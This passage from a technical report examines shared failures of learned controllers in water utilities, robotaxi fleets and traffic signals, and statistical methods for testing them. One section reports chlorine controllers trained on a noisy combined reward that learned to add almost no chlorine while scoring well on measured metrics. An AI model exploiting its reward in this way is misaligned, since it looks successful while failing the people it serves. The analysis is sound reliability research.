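### A learned chlorine controller

The most detailed recent work on learned dosing uses a network from the 1st AI for Drinking Water Chlorination Challenge, a contest listed in IJCAI's *Competitions and Challenges* (2025). The controller adjusts chlorine dosing at five booster stations every five minutes for three simulated days, using readings from 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters. The simulation occasionally adds pathogens or organic matter somewhere in the pipes. No sensor detects this contamination directly, so the controller has to infer it from the chlorine and flow readings.

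In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for this network in several ways and tested them on a held-out three-day scenario. The table gives some of their results on the contest's scales, where lower is better.

| Controller | Breaches of the chlorine limits | Infection risk | Chlorine used |
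|---|---|---|---|
| Constant low dose | 0.114 | 5.160 | 1,296 |
| Constant high dose | 0.840 | 3.612 | 1,080,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, combined reward | 0.114 | 5.160 | 3,637 |
| Evolved network, combined reward | 0.113 | 5.160 | 3,456 |
| Evolved network, goals introduced in stages | 0.463 | 3.627 | 484,300 |

The best controller, in the last row, was trained on two goals at first, with two more added during training. It kept infection risk about as low as the constant high dose did, with less than half the chlorine. The two controllers trained on a combined reward, one by reinforcement learning and one by evolution, added almost no chlorine. Reinforcement learning adjusts one network step by step, while evolution breeds and selects many, but both produced the same bad policy. Monsia and colleagues attribute this to the noisy combined reward that both used. This is a small example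 of a shared error that comes from the training objective, and a utility that bought one controller of each kind would have had no protection against it.

The bad policy is also hard to spot. The researchers left infection risk out of the reward because contamination occurs at random and they could not calculate the risk for each step. The two failed controllers look excellent on the other measures in the table, but they score almost the same as a constant low dose, which reveals the problem.

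The training simulator is another possible source of shared error. EPANET was too slow for training, so Monsia and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate it. One version was trained only to predict the next five-minute step, while another was also trained on longer forecasts. The two were about equally accurate one step ahead, but over 50 steps (roughly four hours) the first version's error score was about six times as high (254 against 43). A short accuracy test would have missed this difference. Every controller trained on the worse version would have learned from the same errors in the simulated chemistry. The researchers used the better version and kept correcting it with new EPANET runs.

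The held-back scenario had different chemistry and contamination from the training runs but the same pipes. Tests on other network layouts and in simulations lasting months are left to future work, and the published tests include no sensor faults. Successful contest entries ranged from hand-written rules to deep reinforcement learning, according to Monsia and colleagues. *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems* (Monsia, Francon and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier entry from the same group, which trained on only two of the contest's five goals. The entry's final controllers differed fourfold in the chlorine they used but hardly at all in how often they broke the limits, and the team acknowledged "little, if any learning".

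### Storm-water pumps that follow one warning

Storm-water controllers have less time to recover, and a regional storm hits all of them at once. *Dimensions of superiority* (Huang, Wang and Dong, 2025) reports that learned control cut flooding and overflow risks by 15–44% on average compared with conventional methods, across 31 past storms in a model of the drainage system in Suzhou, China.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rule-based to Agentic*, used language models to control a simulated sewer network in eastern China. One software agent reads official rain warnings, and another uses these and written operating advice to run seven pumps. The pumps start before the rain to free space in the sewers. Over ten storms, the system cut flooding and overflow by 69–91% compared with the existing water-level rules. An optimiser with unrealistically complete information achieved reductions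 of 79–95%.

Neighbouring cities would share the official warning as a live input, whatever software they used. Tian and colleagues selected storms for which they had warnings, so the test provides little evidence of how the system would handle a storm without one. The system reverts to the existing rules if a proposed action fails its checks, which should limit the harm from a missing warning. A warning of the wrong severity could be worse, because the resulting action might still look reasonable.

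A second language model might not add much protection. The four that Tian and colleagues tried performed about equally well, although ten storms are too few to rule out real differences. Replacing words in the instructions with synonyms changed the results for all four. For the steadiest model, the standard deviation across rewordings was 4.8% of the average. A vendor that rewords its instructions for every customer should therefore test each new wording as it would a software update.

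### Six zones and one demand forecast

Several zones of a water network can easily come to depend on one forecast. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) describes a utility with six reservoirs and 18 demand zones. The researchers built a single learned simulation for it that forecasts a day's demand and the resulting tank levels. The following example has six zones, and all its figures are invented.

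Each zone uses 500 cubic metres of water an hour and has a tank with a floor area of 500 square metres, filled to a depth of 4 metres. Staff want at least 1 metre left in every tank. The change in level follows from a simple balance:

change in level per hour = (water pumped in − water used) / floor area

If the forecast is 10% too low, the scheduler pumps 450 cubic metres an hour into each tank. The water level in each tank then falls by 10 centimetres an hour, and all six reach 1 metre after 30 hours.

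A zone that is short of water can normally draw on others through connecting pipes. Suppose these pipes can keep all six tanks at the same level, and operators stop transfers when the level falls to 2 metres to protect the zones supplying the water. The table shows what happens if nobody corrects the pumping.

| Zones with the low forecast | Total shortfall (m³ per hour) | Fall in every tank (cm per hour) | Transfers stop after | First tank at 1 metre |
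|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 1.7 | 120 hours | 130 hours |
| Three | 150 | 5 | 40 hours | 50 hours |
| All six | 300 | 10 | 20 hours | 30 hours |

Transfers between zones give staff an extra 100 hours when one zone's forecast is wrong. When all six zones' forecasts are wrong, transfers give no extra time, because every tank is falling at the same rate and no zone has water to spare. Operators would stop the transfers after 20 hours, but the transfers would not have helped before then either.

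A real scheduler would also respond to the falling levels. Suppose it replans every 24 hours, aiming to refill the tanks within a day. By the first new plan, each tank is down to 1.6 metres and is 1,200 cubic metres short. The plan adds 50 cubic metres an hour per tank to replace this, which exactly cancels the forecast error, so the tanks stay at 1.6 metres for as long as the error lasts. They don't run dry, but they are too low for transfers, and a burst main or failed pump would now be much more serious. If the forecast were more than 12.5% too low, the tanks would drop below 1 metre before the first new plan. Replanning every six hours, and aiming to refill within six, would limit the fall to 60 centimetres in the original case, though the pumps might have to run when electricity is expensive.

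An alarm based on the same forecast as the pumping plan can fail along with the plan. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (Kley-Holsteg, 2026) describes an optimiser, tested on data from a German utility, whose lower tank limits depend on forecast demand. One limit keeps enough water for an hour of unusually high demand with no pumps running. If the forecast of high demand is 10% too low, that water lasts only 54 minutes, and the tank falls below the intended limit without an alarm. A fixed limit in metres doesn't have this weakness. Kley-Holsteg also found that the demand forecast affected the quality of the pumping plans more than the electricity price forecast did.

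Another conventional approach is to allow for the error in advance. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) adds a term to its tank equations for errors in both the forecast and the model. In the six-zone example, covering a 10% error for 24 hours would require a reserve of 2.4 metres of water in every tank, leaving little storage for saving money on electricity. It is cheaper to catch the error early by comparing measured and forecast demand across all six zones. Higher demand than forecast in all six zones for several hours suggests a forecast error, whereas an excess in one zone may only reflect unusual local demand.

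### The evidence from working utilities

None of the studies or company accounts cited here describes a shared failure of learned controllers at a water utility. That is weak evidence of safety, because so few utilities use such controllers. Kåge, Milić and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning applications in water resource management*, reviewed 40 articles and found that researchers trained their controllers mainly in simulators. A review of AI in urban drainage, *Enhancement of urban drainage system resilience*, found that most studies were at an early stage and that AI was little used in engineering practice. Cyberattacks on water utilities, such as an intruder changing a setting, provide no evidence of how often learned controllers fail together.

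Commercial products are usually designed cautiously. The system in Autodesk Research's *Revolutionizing Water Management* compares learned pump schedules with a baseline and recommends the best. RLCore's product acts more directly, though at Drayton Valley it works within operators' limits. WaterWorld describes it as aimed at chemical dosing, pumping and aeration. Few sites use the product, so there has been little opportunity for a shared failure.

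Some failures may also have gone unrecognised. When tank levels fall over a day or chlorine drifts down over a week, an operator can correct the problem by hand and record a low level or a complaint about the water without mentioning the controller. Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can see every tank and action, but simulations seldom include the conditions most likely to cause trouble. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) warns that even learning methods designed for safety can violate water-supply limits in some worst-case sequences of events.

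## Shared errors in robotaxi fleets and traffic signals

Water utilities may have hours to correct a controller's mistake, but a car that enters a closed lane can hit something within seconds. A robotaxi can usually stop when its software can't resolve a situation, which often protects the passengers but can block a city's roads if hundreds of vehicles stop on the same evening.

A robotaxi's software uses readings from cameras and other sensors to detect objects, predict what other road users will do and choose a path, which it turns into steering and braking commands. Developers train neural networks for much of this work and combine them with hand-written rules. Every vehicle in a fleet runs nearly the same software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns all its vehicles and gives each the latest release. In each of two recall filings from 2025 and 2026, it estimated that 100% of the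 vehicles covered had the defect, as one would expect of a systematic fault.

The table sorts four cases by what the vehicles shared and whether they showed doubt.

| Case | What the vehicles shared | Sign of doubt | How the failures were grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Software, and sometimes the same roadworks | None reported | Up to seven vehicles in a day |
| Stopped school buses, 2025–26 | A faulty software release, at least at first | None from the original fault, but a request for help in one later case | Mostly one vehicle at a time |
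| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Dark traffic signals and one pool of remote staff | Requests for human confirmation | Hundreds of vehicles in one evening |
| Wuhan stoppage, March 2026 | Unknown | The vehicles stopped, for reasons not made public | At least 100 vehicles in one evening |

The systems in the first two cases contain learned components. Waymo doesn't say in its filings whether the faulty parts were learned or written by hand, so outsiders can't attribute the errors to learning alone.

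### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA, describes 13 cases, on three days, of vehicles entering freeway construction zones. One occurred on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19, when vehicles in Phoenix drove past signs closing the ramps. On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

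All 3,871 vehicles in the recall had the flaw, but it only affected a vehicle that reached a certain kind of road closure. Roadworks on a busy route can trigger it in several vehicles within hours. Thirteen unrelated errors would probably have been spread over more days. The filing mentions other events without listing them, so nobody can calculate an error correlation from these dates.

The entries also fit the definition of confidently wrong. Waymo describes vehicles that could enter a construction zone and "drive at speed", and it mentions no stop or request for help first. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a similar ride in May. He recalled construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. Waymo has not published confidence scores from these vehicles, so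 the evidence for their confidence is how they drove.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April entries and again on May 19. It updated the software on every affected vehicle between June 16 and June 29. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the vehicle when it detects that the vehicle may be in such a zone, so a confident detection is no longer needed to trigger a response. This change can't help if the software doesn't detect the zone at all.

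On November 19, Waymo filed another recall over vehicles entering closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the filing lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. In one of them, three vehicles entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) dates this incident to November 5, so it was probably separate from the three on November 9.

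On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. When The Straits Times reported the recall in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo was still working on the remedy and said that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

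Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports. They were rare. At the company's stated rate of over half a million trips a week, 11 entries in 40 days is about one per 260,000 trips, though the rate per freeway trip must be higher because many trips use only surface streets. But three vehicles made the same mistake at the same closure, so the incidents may not have been independent.

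A flaw shared by every vehicle can also produce only one failure. Waymo's other recall of November 19 followed a crash on May 8 at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies reports that a robotaxi stopped as an officer had instructed, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and moved forward into a collision. The robotaxi was confidently wrong and the whole fleet had the same flaw, but few vehicles encounter that sequence of events on the same day. Flooding is a more common trigger. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, and a storm can flood many streets in a city at once.

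### School buses

In the school-bus case, a software update introduced the fault. Waymo's vehicles had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to treat a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as an obstruction. The robotaxi then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or stop arm out. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so testing either part alone could have missed the problem.

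Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo dated the first known event to September 22, and its engineers found the cause in October while studying why such events had become more frequent. They finished installing a correction on November 17, eight weeks after the first event. By then the vehicles had received 12 citations linked to the fault, with no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

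The original error was shared and confident, but the failures were scattered because each robotaxi met a different bus at a different time. The scattered failures were less dangerous than a simultaneous one but harder to recognise as one fault, because any single incident could have looked like an isolated misjudgment. The pattern appeared only when engineers compared incident rates across the fleet, which Waymo could do because it collects data from every vehicle. A utility whose pumps or inverters belong to many owners might not have such records.

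Violations continued after the correction. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that Austin's school district recorded five in November, some of which may have come before the 17th, and another on December 1. The later violations need not all have had the same cause. For an incident on January 12, 2026, the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different sequence. (The NTSB is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

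1. An empty Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus in Austin that was picking up students.
2. It sent a message to a remote assistant asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.
3. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its lights flashing and its stop arms out.
4. The vehicle drove past the bus.

In the Austin incident, the software flagged its uncertainty at the right moment, but the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) contrasts this incident with assurances from seven companies, including Waymo, that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Remote assistance can also become a source of shared error. If a camera view makes a bus's signals hard to see, several assistants may misread them, and the vehicles that follow their advice will repeat the error. Human drivers can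 also make the same mistake together, as when five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin.

NHTSA opened a formal query on November 6, 2026, into whether the 2025 correction was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

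Both statements can be true if most of the later violations happened between November and March. Waymo's statement is encouraging but covers only citations, which depend on someone recording a violation and acting on it. American schools also close for much of the summer, when fewer school buses are running. NHTSA's "most" is hard to interpret because the regulator keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. Without the number of incidents and the miles driven near school buses in each period, outsiders can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. The query is an investigation of the remedy and not a finding that it failed.

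### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic signals. Waymo had designed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But in some cases the software requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to proceed, and the vehicle waited for a reply.

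Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that its vehicles had no notable trouble with the dark signals from about noon, but that at about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed, leaving some vehicles stationary at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. But Mary Ellen Carroll, the director of the city's emergency management department, told a hearing in March that the city had problems with the vehicles almost immediately.

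Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of lasting at least two minutes with the vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says that some had other causes, such as congestion, and that over 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with vehicles. It also reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a vehicle manually.

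A substation fire caused a blackout that disabled traffic signals, and the dark signals held up the robotaxis. The vehicles then delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, The Voice of San Francisco reports from the hearing.

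In this failure, many cars were unsure at the same time and asked staff for confirmation. Each request may have been reasonable, but the staff could not answer them all promptly. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the failure looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

### When vehicles need more help than staff can give

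Suppose N vehicles each send r requests an hour when staff answer promptly, and each request takes a member of staff T hours. The number of staff needed is then:

staff needed = N × r × T

If c staff are available, overload begins when N × r × T exceeds c. Some queues form earlier because requests arrive unevenly.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a worldwide fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their vehicles needed help, and all of them refused to disclose it. The following example therefore uses invented request rates.

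If 20 of the 70 assistants are busy with vehicles in other cities, 50 are left for 800 vehicles in a blackout. Each request takes one minute, so the 50 assistants can answer 3,000 an hour. On a normal day, each vehicle sends a request every two hours, and the resulting 400 requests an hour keep only about seven assistants busy. In the blackout, each vehicle drives for an average of nine minutes before it needs help again. If assistants replied promptly, each vehicle would send a request about every ten minutes, and answering the resulting 4,800 requests an hour would take 80 assistants.

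The queue doesn't grow forever, because a stationary vehicle sends no new requests. The assistants release 50 vehicles a minute, and each drives for nine minutes, so about 450 vehicles are moving at any time:

vehicles moving = c × (driving time between requests) / (staff time per request)

The other 350 are stationary, and each request keeps a vehicle waiting for about seven minutes. The table shows how quickly the situation changes as requests become more frequent.

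| Driving time between requests | Staff needed | Vehicles stationary | Time stationary per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 minutes | 7 | 7 | 1 minute |
| 15 minutes | 50 | 50 | 1 minute |
| 9 minutes | 80 | 350 | 7 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 200 | 650 | 13 minutes |

A company with seven times as many assistants as it needs on a normal day can still have almost half its vehicles in the area stopped during a blackout. Staffing based on average demand fails because many requests arrive at once, just as operating reserve based on average losses fails when many losses occur at once.

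The order in which staff answer vehicles' requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Answering a vehicle at the back of such a jam doesn't help until the one in front moves. Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. A blackout that also disabled mobile networks would have been worse, since the vehicles might have received no replies at all.

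An operator can reduce any of the quantities in the formula or add staff. Suspending the service reduces N. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should allow it to act sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that vehicles there need less confirmation. This reduces r, which makes a jam less likely and would have helped in San Francisco, but it makes the vehicles depend more on a shared input and on their own classifications. A request for confirmation gives a person a chance to notice that a vehicle has wrongly classified a working signal as dark, so with fewer requests, a perception error shared across the fleet is more likely to go uncorrected.

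### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected, and some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. Videos appeared to show other cars hitting stopped robotaxis, but police reported no injuries.

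The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police called the outage a "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation. No fuller official account appears to have followed. A passenger told Jiemian News that an automated message in one vehicle cited a "network issue" (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a fault in cloud communication or in the driving algorithms had triggered a safe stop.

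So many vehicles stopping on one evening points to a common cause, which could be a lost connection, a faulty server or a software fault on the vehicles. None of the published evidence points to a mistake in perception, and a vehicle that was confidently wrong about the road would not stop. The stoppage is good evidence that a fleet can fail together, but it does not show how often learned driving software makes shared errors.

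Stopping in a lane can be dangerous, especially on the elevated roads where some of the vehicles stopped. The section on fallback controllers covers when a stop is safe. The Chinese government treated the event as more than one company's problem. A few weeks later, it suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

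### Fewer crashes on average

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. It told the March hearing that in San Francisco, crashes causing serious injury or worse were down by 88%. These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend partly on how well the human benchmark matches the roads and conditions the robotaxis drive in. But the differences are large, and the fleet was covering over four million miles a week by February 2026. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though accidents involving its vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

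This is strong evidence about ordinary driving. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver can reasonably focus on the average, but a city preparing its hospitals and fire service also needs to know how many vehicles could fail at once, which the average doesn't measure.

For example, suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes a year over a fleet's mileage, and the fleet has 18, or 82% fewer. Suppose also that each year there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that causes 1,000 injury crashes in a single hour. The fault adds ten crashes a year to the fleet's long-run average, bringing it to 28, which is still 72% fewer than human drivers would have. But in a year when the fault occurs, the fleet has 1,018 injury crashes, more than ten times as many as human drivers would have, and 1,000 of them happen within an hour.

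The fleet's record would probably give no warning. If the chance of the fault is 1% a year, there is a 95% chance that five years would pass without it, and the statistics for those years would show the full 82% reduction. (The section on testing explains what a given number of miles can prove.) Nobody knows whether the real chance is 1% a year, far less, or more. None of the four cases here came close to this scale of injury, and a shared fault may well leave the vehicles' collision avoidance working. In the school-bus recall, Waymo said that the sensors used to avoid pedestrians and collisions remained fully functional.

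Crash statistics also leave out some of the harm. The ambulance that waited 40 minutes in San Francisco doesn't count as a crash, and neither does a robotaxi that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone. The DMV's ban, which concerns a recurring error on one type of road, is therefore compatible with Waymo's safety figures. The company's vehicles still carry passengers on surface streets.

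Human drivers' errors are also partly correlated. Ice or fog can cause many crashes on one morning, and drivers copy one another, as some may have done at the school bus in Austin. But a software update can change how an entire robotaxi fleet drives overnight, whereas a city's human drivers cannot all be changed that quickly. A fair comparison between a fleet and the same number of human drivers would include their worst days as well as their averages.

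### Learned traffic signals

Unlike robotaxis, traffic signals have the conflict monitor described earlier, so a bad policy is more likely to cause long queues than a collision at the junction. A queue can still delay an ambulance or stretch back onto a freeway.

Most traffic signals follow fixed timings or simple hand-written rules, such as extending a green light while cars keep passing over a detector in the road. Widely used adaptive systems, including Britain's SCOOT and Australia's SCATS, adjust the timings to measured traffic using conventional calculations rather than machine learning. Google's Green Light project uses traffic data and AI to recommend timings, which city engineers can accept or reject. With reinforcement learning, a policy learns to choose which direction gets the next green by earning more reward for shorter waits. Researchers have developed such policies mainly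 in simulation.

A failed detector could make such a policy confidently wrong. Suppose a road carries 600 cars an hour towards a junction, and its detector sticks at "no cars". A policy rewarded for short waits would have no basis for giving that road a green light. The queue would grow by ten cars a minute, reaching 50 cars, or about 350 metres, after five minutes. The policy's estimate of its own performance would stay high because its inputs show nobody waiting.

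A rule that guarantees every road some green time may not stop a queue from growing. If the road gets ten seconds of green after every two minutes of red, about five cars leave in each cycle while 22 arrive, so the queue grows by nearly eight cars a minute. A conventional controller can handle the same fault better if it recognises that the detector has failed and switches that road to a normal fixed timing. An engineer can add this check to a learned controller too, but it may miss the fault because a stuck detector can look like an empty road at night.

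A broken detector affects only one junction at first. A shared error is more likely where many junctions use the same camera software, because low sun or snow could make all the cameras undercount cars at once. Neighbouring junctions might then hold back the same stream of traffic, and none of their controllers would detect a queue.

The speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 provide the closest field evidence of how a learned policy copes with changing traffic, although they do not control signals. Hand-written rules overrode the policy more often in the eastbound peak. This doesn't prove that the policy was wrong each time, but it means that the system's good results at peak hours depended more on those rules. A simulation that tests a learned signal policy without such rules may therefore poorly predict how a deployed system would behave, and one that includes them should report how often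 they override the policy.

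## Testing before and during release

A test covers only the conditions it includes, so it can miss large shared failures, which often occur only under rare conditions. Developers can run a controller and count its failures, search deliberately for failures, or prove limits on what the controller will do. They can also release it in stages so that any flaw they missed does less damage.

### What a clean record can prove

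Suppose a controller has handled n independent cases without failing. If its true chance of failure in each case is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The true rate is therefore below about 3/n at 95% confidence, which gives the earlier figure of 0.3% for 1,000 clean battery calls.

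American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the same rule, a robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is no higher. That would take 75 weeks at Waymo's four million miles a week. One fatal crash during that time would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles.

Some equipment has to be far more reliable than this. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. On average, the first failure would appear after more than a million years of testing one copy, or after 114 years of testing 10,000 copies at once.

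They found an exception for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. If a controller receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing time falls to about 32 years. A developer could now split the tests across 1,000 processors and finish in about 12 days. The calculation does not fit an hourly pump scheduler well, because it treats every input as an independent trial, and a tank's level depends on what the pump did in earlier hours. The result would also depend on how accurately the simulation represents the tank.

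Finding and fixing faults through testing has diminishing returns. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe a command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure, after 40 failures and repairs, was about 1/22 of the time already spent on testing. After 130 failures, it was only 1/70. The faults that cause frequent failures are found first, leaving those that rarely cause them. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In a fleet of 5,000 units, such a fault would cause an error about once a year.

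A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious assessor counts only the evidence gathered since the last change. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a program has run for some time without failure, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running for that long again without failure. A vendor's history helps a little. If all n of its previous releases met their reliability target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good releases, the eleventh still has a 1-in-12 chance of falling short.

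### Why fleet hours are not independent trials

The 3/n rule fails badly when many units share a policy and a trigger. Suppose 5,000 inverters in one region run for a year without a failure. If each unit's year counted as an independent trial, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/5,000, or 0.0006 per unit per year.

If an unusual ice storm hits the region once every five years on average and makes every inverter fail, the true rate is 0.2 failures per unit per year, more than 300 times the supposed limit. The fleet would still have had an 82% chance of getting through its first year without such a storm, and adding inverters in the same region would not have changed that chance.

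| Trial fleet | Chance of no storm in one year | Chance of no storm in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units in one region | 82% | 37% |
| 5,000 units in one region | 82% | 37% |
| 500 units in each of ten regions with independent weather | 14% | Less than 0.01% |

Trials for this kind of failure are counted in region-years, not unit-years. A test in one region would have to run for 15 years to have a 95% chance of including the storm, but a test across ten regions would need only a year and a half. A utility testing a new controller therefore learns more about the effects of weather from a few units in many places than from many units in one place.

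Spreading the units out doesn't help with a trigger that reaches all of them at once, such as a faulty update. The robotaxi fleet's 75 weeks of driving would provide hundreds of millions of miles of evidence about ordinary crashes, but less than a year and a half of evidence about events that affect the whole fleet.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Developers can save time by searching for failures in simulation. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls disturbances, such as sensor errors or gusts of wind, to make the controller fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The algorithm receives a large reward for causing a failure, plus the sum of the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities. These logarithms are negative, and most negative for the least likely disturbances,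 so the search favours the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure.

For example, a tank might overflow after three independent sensor errors in a row, each with a chance of 1 in 100, or after a single error with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The first route has a probability of one in a million and the second is 100 times likelier, so the algorithm should select the second, and an engineer then knows to fix it first. But the search doesn't measure how often the controller would fail overall, and it may find no failures even when some exist.

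Importance sampling can estimate the overall rate. The tester makes rare conditions common in the simulator, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this:

weight of a run = real probability of its conditions / probability used in the simulator

Suppose a battery policy tends to fail when a deep voltage dip, which happens on 1 day in 1,000, coincides with a line being out for maintenance, which is the case on 1 day in 50. The tester makes each condition occur in half of the simulated days. A day with both then has a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.02/0.5) = 0.00008. If the policy fails on 100 of 1,000 simulated days, all of them with both conditions, the estimate is:

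100 × 0.00008 / 1,000 = 0.000008 failures a day, or one in 125,000 days

Ordinary simulation would need about 12.5 million days to produce 100 failures.

This estimate has two weaknesses. Only about 250 of the simulated days had neither condition, and by the 3/n rule, seeing no failures on them shows that the policy fails on fewer than 1.2% of ordinary days. The tester needs a separate, much larger set of ordinary runs to rule out failures on such days. The estimate also assumes that dips and outages are independent. If bad weather causes both, so that the line is out on a fifth of the days with a deep dip, the true rate is ten times the estimate.

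Driving simulators use a related method. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous moves when these were most likely to cause a crash, then weighted the results to correct for the added danger. This let them estimate crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic. The surrounding cars still have to drive as people might, because an autonomous vehicle can't always avoid a driver who is trying to hit it.

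These searches are especially useful for fleets, because a scenario that makes one copy of a policy fail will usually do the same to every copy that encounters it. But the searches can't find a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator. A simulation that gave every inverter the grid's true frequency would not have reproduced the false frequency readings during the Blue Cut fire.

### Failure patterns of grid agents

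Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected a large set of simulated failures in *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*. They studied agents that relieve overloaded lines by switching connections inside substations. Each agent faced 1,662 week-long scenarios on a model grid with 118 substations, and each scenario ran ten times with different random events. The simulator included an adversary that disconnected lines.

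One of the three agents is a baseline that does nothing. The "Senior" agent combines a learned policy with hand-written rules, and the "Topology" agent extends it by looking for better overall grid layouts. The baseline failed in 99% of its runs, the Senior agent in 70% and the Topology agent in 69%. A statistical method sorted the 39,635 total failures into five clusters according to the state of the grid just before each failure.

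| Main feature of the cluster | Do-nothing baseline | Senior agent | Topology agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many substations switched | 10% | 61% | 58% |
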